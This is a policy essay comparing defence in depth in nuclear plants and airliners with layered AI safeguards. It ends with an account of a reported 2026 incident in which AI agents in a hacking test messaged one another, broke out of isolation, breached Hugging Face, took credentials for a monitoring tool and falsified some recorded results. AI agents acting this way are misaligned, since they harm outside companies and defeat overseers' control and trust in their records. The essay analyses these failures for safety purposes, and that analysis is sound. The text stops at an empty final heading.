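The certificate may be wrong or out of date. Suppose a developer obtains one in January and in April finds a simple way to make the model give instructions for a weapon. If the certificate is a complete defence, the developer has less reason to fix the problem before its next review, and victims bear the losses from the certifier's mistake. In nuclear power, by contrast, the operator keeps prime responsibility even after a regulator approves a design.

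A certificate could instead count as evidence that the developer took care, which victims could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a new danger. Developers would still gain something from certification, but the duty would not pass to the certifier. A legislature could also limit the protection to punitive damages, so that developers would still be liable for compensation.

The FRONTIER Act does not let its private verifiers delegate their responsibility. According to the summary from the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment "while remaining fully responsible". If a subcontractor misses a weakness in a model's cybersecurity, the verifier is still responsible for that part of its report.

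The summary has no equivalent sentence about developers and their contractors. A developer that must follow its own framework is presumably in breach if a contractor causes it to depart from that framework, but it could argue otherwise when the framework gives the task to the contractor. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the sentence about verifiers to developers as well.

### Open-weight models

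Non-delegable responsibility is hardest to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. A nuclear licence holder has prime responsibility because it runs the plant and can shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model has given up both kinds of control over the copies that other people run.

Critics of developer liability can argue that it would punish a company for what strangers do with its model. An aircraft manufacturer is liable for a defective wing, but not for every decision a pilot makes. Open weights also let researchers study a model closely, let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and help small companies avoid depending on a few suppliers. If developers had to insure against every possible misuse, those with the most to lose might stop publishing weights, while companies outside the courts' jurisdiction kept publishing them.

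The opposing argument is that the developer chose to give up control. It knew that it could not recall the weights and that somebody would try to remove the safeguards. Only the developer could have tested the model before its release. Whoever misuses the model may also be anonymous or unable to pay. If publishing the weights ended the developer's responsibility, a company could avoid liability by choosing the release method that gives it the least control.

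The Future of Life Institute's bill takes a middle position by making a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model, for five years after release. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but published weights can still cause harm after five years. Another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no foreseeability test or time limit, so a court would have to decide whether the open-weight clause narrows that liability or merely repeats part of it.

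A duty that attaches to the decision to release a model's weights is easier to defend, because the developer controls that decision completely. Similarly, although a pilot flies the aircraft, the manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse before selling it. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to remove the safeguards itself, fine-tune the model for the most dangerous tasks and measure the resulting risk. If the risk exceeded the regulator's limit, the developer could not publish the weights and rely on users to keep the safeguards in place. If the model passed, responsibility for later changes would move mainly to the people who made them, but the developer would remain liable for dangers that a competent test should have found.

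This would allow most open-weight releases and stop the few that no user-removable safeguard could make safe. It would not address abilities that appear only years later, when better tools make an old model more useful to an attacker. Some of that risk would fall on the public, and a legislature would have to decide whether the benefits of open weights justify it or whether developers should pay into a common compensation fund.

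## How layered protection is designed in reactors and aircraft

In reactors and aircraft, defence in depth is a set of design rules, and a regulator can check compliance using drawings, test records and maintenance logs. The rules require layers of protection and evidence that no single event can disable them all. Producing that evidence is usually much harder than adding a layer.

### The five levels in a reactor

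The standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group of nuclear safety experts. It starts with the physical barriers between radioactive material and the public. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid fuel itself, the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. These barriers need protection because a single accident can break them one after another. Fuel that loses its cooling water can burst its tubes, melt through the vessel and then threaten the containment. The report therefore describes five levels of defence, made up of the equipment, procedures and people that keep the barriers intact.

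Level 1 prevents abnormal operation. The designer chooses good steel and makes the pipe thicker than it needs to be, and the operator inspects the welds for years. The advisory group gives prevention the highest priority because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it leaves its normal state.

Level 2 controls small problems before they become accidents. If the pipe starts to leak, instruments detect the falling pressure or water level. Automatic controls or the operators then bring the plant back to normal, or shut it down.

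Level 3 deals with accidents that the designers planned for, such as a complete break of the pipe. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, so emergency pumps inject water to keep it from melting. The containment building holds in the steam.

Level 4 is for accidents worse than the designers planned for, such as a pipe break followed by the failure of every emergency pump. Severe accidents usually develop slowly enough for staff to improvise, for example by connecting any source of fresh water or by releasing gas through a filtered vent to protect the containment. A company may not use these measures to excuse a weak design at the earlier levels.

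Level 5 protects people outside the plant after a large release. The authorities measure radiation, tell residents to shelter or leave, and restrict local food. The advisory group insists on planning for these measures even where the other four levels look strong.

Early designers worked with roughly the first three levels. The industry added accident management and emergency planning as it studied severe accidents, especially after Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA's method for assessing the levels covers staffing, training and safety culture as well as equipment.

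All layers of protection should normally be available whenever a reactor is producing power. An operator may not run the plant with one layer missing on the grounds that the others still work. This rule keeps operators from using one layer as an excuse to neglect another.

Even reactors have a few single points of failure. If the pressure vessel suddenly broke apart, no independent layer of protection could be relied on to handle the consequences. Designers therefore take several precautions to make a rupture very unlikely, including better materials, larger safety margins and regular inspections.

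### Redundancy, separation and diversity

Redundancy means having more equipment than the job requires. If one pump can cool the reactor, the designer installs two or more. This protects against random faults, such as a worn bearing in one pump.

A single flood can disable two pumps in the same room. Physical separation reduces this risk by putting them behind different walls, at different heights or at opposite ends of the building. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around electrical cables. The fire spread along the cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, which were redundant but had cables that ran too close together.

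Separation does not help if both pumps have the same design flaw or come from the same bad batch. Diversity means doing the job in different ways, for example with one electric pump and one steam-driven pump. It also protects against some human errors, because a wrong maintenance instruction for the electric pump will probably not apply to the steam pump.

Diversity means mechanics have to learn two machines and the company gathers less experience with each. If one type of pump has an excellent record and the only alternative is unfamiliar, two copies of the proven pump may be safer than one of each. The designer has to judge whether a defect shared by both copies is more likely than a fault in the unfamiliar pump.

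Barriers can also look more independent than they are. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* gives the example of physical protection against intruders. Some barriers detect an intruder and others delay one, but all of them depend on somebody responding. If the guards do not come, a second fence delays the intruder but does not stop them.

### The mathematics of independence

Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in every million times.

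Engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. Let *q* be the chance that one channel fails when needed, and let *β* (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause affecting both channels. Then the chance that both fail is approximately

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The total is about 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the figure for independent channels.

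| Arrangement | Chance that every channel fails |
| --- | --- |
| Two channels, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | about 1 in 9,900 |
| Three channels, 10% of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | about 1 in 91,000 |

Adding a third channel reduces the risk by less than 1 per cent, whereas cutting shared failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces it about ninefold. A designer who can afford only one improvement should therefore usually move or replace a channel instead of adding a copy.

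The simple model is too pessimistic for some systems with three or more channels, since a shared cause may disable only two of them. A greater weakness is that *β* is hard to estimate when shared failures are rare. The IAEA's advisory group says probability studies assess some risks poorly, including common-cause effects, software reliability and some human errors. It therefore wants fixed design rules to limit these risks, regardless of the calculated probability.

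Independent layers also make it easier to gather evidence of reliability. A company can observe a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in ordinary service records, but it can hardly ever observe a rate of 1 in a million directly. Two independent channels that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will fail together about 1 time in a million, so the company needs only a moderate record for each. If it has one channel, or two that can fail from the same cause, it has to prove the much lower rate from much less data.

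### What nuclear law requires

Principle 8 of the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* makes defence in depth the main way to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. It calls for "consecutive and independent levels of protection", arranged so that no single technical, human or organisational failure can cause harm. Including organisational failures makes this requirement demanding, because one decision to cut the maintenance budget can weaken every pump in the plant, however far apart the pumps are. The principles are binding on the IAEA's own operations, but governments may choose whether to adopt them.

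The European Union put the levels into binding law in 2014, when it amended its nuclear safety directive after the Fukushima accident. Article 8b obliges member states to require defence in depth where it applies. These defences must minimise the impact of extreme natural hazards and unintended man-made ones, prevent and control abnormal operation, and control both the accidents that designers planned for and severe conditions beyond them. The article also calls for suitable emergency arrangements at the plant. It does not mention independence. Only the directive's introductory recitals do, and they limit it to what is reasonably practicable.

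American law has a more specific test, the single-failure criterion. It appears in the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A), which set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. A single failure is an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence causes several failures, they count as one. Emergency cooling, for example, must still work after any single failure, even if the plant has lost its outside electricity supply.

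Suppose a designer installs two emergency pumps, each large enough to cool the reactor alone. If both draw water through one valve, the design fails the test, because a stuck valve would stop both pumps. If the designer adds a second valve but both motors run on power from one switchboard, the design still fails. The designer has to keep tracing pipes, cables and controls until the pumps share nothing whose failure would stop both.

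The test is easy to apply to a drawing, but it doesn't account for how likely each failure is. Two pumps that each fail one time in ten pass as easily as two that each fail one time in 1,000, so other rules have to ensure that the pumps are reliable. The test also doesn't cover two unrelated failures at the same time. If one of two pumps is apart for repair and the other fails, none is left, which is one reason for installing three or four.

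A larger problem is that the analyst has to notice the shared cause. The NRC's *Item C-13* records a concern from its advisory committee about multiple failures that the criterion cannot predict. Examples include failures that trigger one another, and plants where the control and protection systems use the same sensors. If a shared sensor reads too low, that single fault may cause the controls to raise the reactor's power and also keep the protection system from shutting it down. The NRC dealt with the concern through six other safety issues.

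### How rare must an aircraft failure be?

Aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure would be dangerous, and they limit how likely failures can be. Section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers most systems on large airliners, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised it effective 26 September 2024. A manufacturer must work out how each system could fail, classify how severe the result would be, and show that more severe results are less likely.

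The regulation uses terms such as "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, gives approximate probabilities for these terms.

| Class | Effect | Term in the regulation | Approximate limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
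| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit for each catastrophic system failure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every possible failure together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion flight hours.

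That limit applies to each failure condition, so the risk for a whole aircraft can be higher. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in those hours. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine such accidents on average. Accidents would be rare only if most failure conditions were much rarer than the limit. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe.

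The regulation requires both that a catastrophic failure be sufficiently improbable and that no single failure can cause one, however reliable the part. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) already recommended the single-failure requirement, and the 2024 revision added it to the general rule for aircraft systems. The FAA will disregard a single failure only if any experienced person would agree that it will not happen, and the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to show this.

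The definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent". Suppose two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the probabilities suggests that both will fail on the same one-hour flight once in 10 billion flights. But if the manufacturer cannot show that the failures are independent, they count as a single failure and the design breaks the rule.

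Manufacturers look for shared causes of failure in several ways. They go through the aircraft zone by zone to see what a leak or a loose part could damage nearby. They study outside events, such as lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

#### Hidden failures

A broken backup can go unnoticed because it causes no trouble until it is needed. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it happens. Before they were revised, FAA rules did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and just one more failure would cause a catastrophe.

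Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or minimise how long they can stay hidden. The FAA sets stricter conditions where two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the chance of the remaining failure must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Together, these limits allow a 1 in 100 million chance per flight hour, which is ten times too high for a catastrophic failure, so the manufacturer must do better on at least one of them.

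Inspection is often the cheapest way to do this. If a backup valve breaks on average once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken never rises above about 1 in 1,000. If they check it only every 10,000 hours, the chance can reach 1 in 100. The new rule therefore requires the aircraft's maintenance to include the inspections that a safety calculation depends on.

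#### An event outside the calculation

Rules other than Section 25.1309(b) cover engines that throw out broken parts. In 1989, a disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst over Iowa. The aircraft's three hydraulic systems had separate supplies of fluid, but their lines all ran through the tail, and fragments cut the lines of all three. The crew lost normal control and steered to an airport by changing the power of the two remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

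### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The layers of protection worked at first. The three running reactors shut down, and emergency diesel generators started powering the cooling systems.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant. The operator, TEPCO, had planned for about 6 metres, and the main buildings stood only 10 metres above sea level. Water flooded the basements that held most of the generators, as well as switchboards and batteries. Of the plant's 13 emergency generators, only one kept supplying power. Two others survived the flood but could not deliver electricity, because the water had ruined their switchboards.

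The failures extended beyond level 3, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. Control room staff lost their lights and instruments, and used car batteries to read some gauges. Valves for venting the containment needed electricity or compressed air, so the accident management measures of level 4 were slow and dangerous to carry out. The off-site emergency centre, part of level 5, had lost power and communications in the earthquake, and officials later abandoned it as radiation rose.

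The generator that kept working shows how greater independence could have helped. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami wrecked. It also stood above the flooded basements and had a working switchboard. Staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. Reactor 4 was not separate enough from reactor 3. It had no fuel in its core, but hydrogen from reactor 3 reached its building through connected vent pipes and exploded.

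Nuclear engineers already knew of the weakness. In 1996, the IAEA's advisory group warned that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company asked for more study and did not strengthen the plant in time.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, conclude that Fukushima raised many questions but "confirmed the merits" of defence in depth. They work for EDF, which operates France's reactors and has an interest in the existing approach. They are right that the plant lacked the independence between layers that the approach requires. But the same argument could excuse any accident, because analysts can always find layers that were not independent after the fact. A better test is whether companies find and fix shared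 causes of failure before an accident, and TEPCO found the one at Fukushima but did not fix it.

In *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the IAEA's advisory group concludes from experience since 1996 that plants need adequate independence between levels, better protection against hazards and more attention to limiting the consequences of accidents. It also warns about small modular reactors, because several may stand on one site and share a control room or a pool. If regulators plan the emergency zone for a release from one reactor, it may be too small if a flood damages three.

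### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also led to the similar crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157.

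Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that was moving the tail. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the usual fail-safe approach would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The regulator, the FAA, certified the aircraft without correcting this weakness.

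The pilots were supposed to be an independent layer, but the faulty sensor interfered with their work too. It made the control column shake, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews had to diagnose a system they had probably not been trained on amid misleading alarms from the same sensor that had triggered it.

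After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by too much. It also limited the software to one activation per event and reduced its power so that pilots could always overcome it. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. Switching off is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. A system that has to keep working would need a third sensor, or another source of information, to show which reading is wrong.

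The aviation rules therefore depend heavily on the first step, judging how bad a failure would be, because later calculations cannot correct a judgment that is too optimistic. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers can count on the crew in some cases, but not as a replacement for proper design. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In 2020, Congress had required the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilot response times more clearly.

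### Can extra layers make a system more dangerous?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their many parts interact in unexpected ways, and failures spread too quickly for anyone to understand them. Perrow thought nuclear plants were a clear case. Extra safeguards can make the problem worse, because each one adds parts and interactions and may hide faults in the others.

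One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, whose designers added metal plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966, one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

At Three Mile Island, maintenance staff had left the valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators. Nobody noticed until the main supply failed. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. However, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, so the accident is also evidence that layered protection works.

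A new safeguard makes a plant safer only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose a plant needs its protection system once a year, and the system fails one time in 10,000. On average, the plant will have 10 accidents in 100,000 years. A new layer that stops 90 per cent of them prevents nine, so it must cause fewer than nine over the same period by interfering with normal operation or hiding other faults. Designers often count the accidents that a safeguard prevents much more carefully than those it might cause.

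The nuclear industry partly accepts Perrow's point. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) acknowledges that safety measures add to the complexity of nuclear plants. It lists simpler design, operation and maintenance among the aims for future reactors, and warns that an intended improvement may do more harm than good. But it rejects the idea that high technology is itself dangerous, and describes such technology as the means by which the industry achieves safety.

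In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all complex operations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without expecting punishment. During dangerous work, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop flight operations on a carrier.

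These practices address the hidden faults that worried Perrow. A crew that reports small errors will probably find a closed valve before an emergency exposes it. The research also explains how people can be a useful extra layer if they have the information and authority to intervene. The 737 MAX pilots had the authority to switch off the tail motor, but lacked much of the information they needed.

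However, the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not easily show that their habits caused the success. A navy can also spend more on training and spare staff than most companies would. Serious accidents are so rare that a good record over ten or twenty years may be partly luck. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, both because these accidents are rare and because he did not say how often a "normal" accident should happen.

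Commercial aviation is the best evidence against the strongest version of Perrow's argument. Airliners have become much more complex since 1984, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen substantially. His narrower warning still holds, because an added safeguard needs the same scrutiny as the system it protects. A regular check could have found the closed valves at Three Mile Island with little effort. At Fukushima, the switchboards needed to be moved or waterproofed before the tsunami, since even an excellent crew could not run the pumps without power.

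## How layered safeguards work in frontier AI, and how independent they are

Frontier AI developers also layer their safeguards. Shared weaknesses are harder to find in these layers than in a reactor, where an engineer can trace pumps and cables on a drawing, because several AI safeguards are trained models whose weaknesses no drawing shows. The evidence about the safeguards' independence comes from developers' own tests, a theoretical comparison of training techniques and an unusually well-documented failure in July 2026.

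### The layers a developer uses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, has most of the safeguard layers in use today. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers both the danger that people may misuse the model and the danger that the model may take harmful actions nobody authorised.

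| Layer | What it is meant to stop | Nearest nuclear level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering of training data | The model learning dangerous knowledge or bad habits | 1 |
| Training for safe behaviour | Harmful answers and unauthorised actions | 1 |
| Access limits | Untrusted users reaching dangerous abilities | 1 |
| Security of model weights | Theft of the model | 1 |
| Input and output classifiers | Harmful requests and answers that training did not prevent | 2 |
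| Monitoring | Misuse or unauthorised actions that develop over many steps | 2 |
| Isolation from outside networks | A misbehaving model reaching real systems | 3 |
| Incident response | Further harm after the other layers have failed | 4 and 5 |

Developers publish little about data filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has a short section on training data, and its only example of what the filters reduce is personal information. Safety training gets much more space. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

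Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers, and some of OpenAI's also read the model's internal activity. The monitoring system checks the model's actions and its chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem), and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI initially limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it encrypts the saved copies of the model.

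At level 3, isolation can contain a model during a test, but a released model works through its customers' computers and accounts, so it has no equivalent of a reactor's containment building. Level 4 depends on the developer being able to stop every copy of the model. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt a given kind of test across the company. If thieves steal the weights or the developer publishes them, its classifiers, monitoring and off switch no longer apply to those copies.

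Level 5 is the thinnest. Authorities near a nuclear plant know in advance which villages they may have to evacuate, but an AI system could attack a company anywhere, and that company may have only its own security staff to rely on. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends layered safeguards and discusses making society more resilient to harm that gets past them. Hospitals, software companies and public health agencies would do much of that work, so a duty on developers alone cannot provide level 5.

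### What a test of one layer leaves out

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version, and acknowledges in the system card that the tests measure only one layer. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the test requests. If a classifier caught 99 per cent of the resulting harmful answers, about 1 attempt in 1,200 would succeed.

This calculation assumes that the classifier catches requests that have already got past the model as often as it catches others. If a disguise that gets past the model also gets past the classifier half the time, about 1 attempt in 24 succeeds. A regulator therefore needs to know the classifier's failure rate on requests that got past the model, which can be far higher than its overall failure rate.

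An attacker can also keep trying. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 1,200 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. A popular model may face thousands of attacks in a day, whereas a reactor's pumps might face a real emergency once in decades. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series.

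### Ten techniques and one shared cause

Five safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent. If a tenth of their failures have a cause that disables all five, the beta-factor model used for reactors gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)⁵ ≈ 1 in 1,000

Almost all of the combined failure rate comes from the shared cause, because the second term is only about 1 in 17 billion. To reduce the combined rate to one in a million, the developer would have to cut the shared fraction from a tenth of failures to one in 10,000.

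Leonard Dung and Florian Mai use a similar example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, comparing one technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, the combined rate is still 10 per cent. If a tenth of their failures are shared, the beta-factor model gives a combined rate of about 1 per cent, which is no better than the single technique.

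#### Seven techniques compared

Dung and Mai then ask how far real techniques share their weaknesses. They chose seven ways of training or designing a safe model:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI rates the answers, using rules that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
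- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

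They checked each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
| --- | --- |
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate is unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI is unclear |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
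| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI is unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

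Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current methods, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer that used all three could say it had three layers, but a model that faked good behaviour might defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition threatens both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

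The paper recommends giving some priority to techniques with unusual weaknesses, even if they fail more often. Suppose a developer's main technique fails one time in 100. Adding an equally reliable one that shares half its failures reduces the combined failure rate to about 1 in 200. Adding one that fails one time in 10, but independently of the first, reduces it to 1 in 1,000.

Dung and Mai stress that these findings are tentative. They judged each case by argument and did not estimate how likely any condition is. Their summary table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, so all seven techniques belong to the first level of defence. The comparison is good evidence that stacking training methods is a weak form of defence in depth,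 but it does not show whether a classifier or a sandbox would fail for the same reasons.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on that question. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work on a task. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on its own systems, whereas an outside firm had arranged the tests in which models from four developers entered other companies' systems.

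| Layer | State during the test | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe-behaviour training | Present | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Production classifiers, safety instructions and automatic review | Switched off or absent | They could not stop anything |
| Isolation of agents from each other | Present | About 1,200 agents communicated |
| Isolation from the internet | Present | Agents reached outside systems |
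| Monitoring of reasoning | Focused on internal coding work | It did not stop the agents |
| Security alerts | Present | They revealed suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July |
| Incident response | Present | Staff repaired one route, then resumed testing |

OpenAI describes the warnings in its technical report on the incident. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

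Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The safeguards that worked best were therefore those of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

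#### Were the causes shared?

Several layers failed for shared reasons. The most obvious was the internal service that supplied software packages to many separate tests. Agents used it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, so one component undermined two kinds of isolation. OpenAI had provided the service partly as a safety measure, to reduce the agents' direct contact with outside networks. Like the metal plates that came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor, it created a danger its designers had not planned for.

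OpenAI removed several more layers at once by running the models without the safeguards that protect the public versions, as Anthropic had done in its hacking tests. This left isolation as the main barrier under the conditions that most encouraged the models to probe it. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

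The agents also had a common origin. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces most of the activity to tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched from only a few models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, focused on 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI found that training had rewarded earlier versions of this behaviour, such as cheating and unauthorised communication. Because copies of a model share the same training, they are likely to share the habits it produced.

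Communication between agents made the shared weakness much worse. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the isolation. If 20,000 agents work separately, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one finds it, but only about two are likely to get through. If they can share what they find, one discovery is enough for all of them to get through.

The test itself gave many agents a reason to look for gaps. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks would have been a useful level 1 safeguard, and perhaps cheaper than adding another network barrier.

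People interpreted the alerts too narrowly as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some of the warnings could have prompted an earlier response. In July its staff fixed the faults they had found in the service, but incident leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating. A nuclear operator following conservative decision-making would have kept the tests shut down until it understood why separate agents were working together.

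#### Could the agents alter the evidence?

Monitoring is independent only if the model cannot change the records. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it analysed. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different records. The changes METR saw were small trials, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, but METR warns that it could have missed more careful changes.

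METR could not read so many long transcripts by hand, so its analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR says its AI assistants were often unreliable, but it has no evidence that they hid anything. Even so, a different developer's model would have been a better choice for at least some of the checking, because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. METR and OpenAI had also agreed that the investigation would not cover how well the safeguards had worked, so most of the evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

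On 19 July, agents still operating inside OpenAI's systems gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert less than three hours earlier, and OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. But an attacker who has a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with the tool, so it was less separate from the agents than it should have been.

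#### What OpenAI changed

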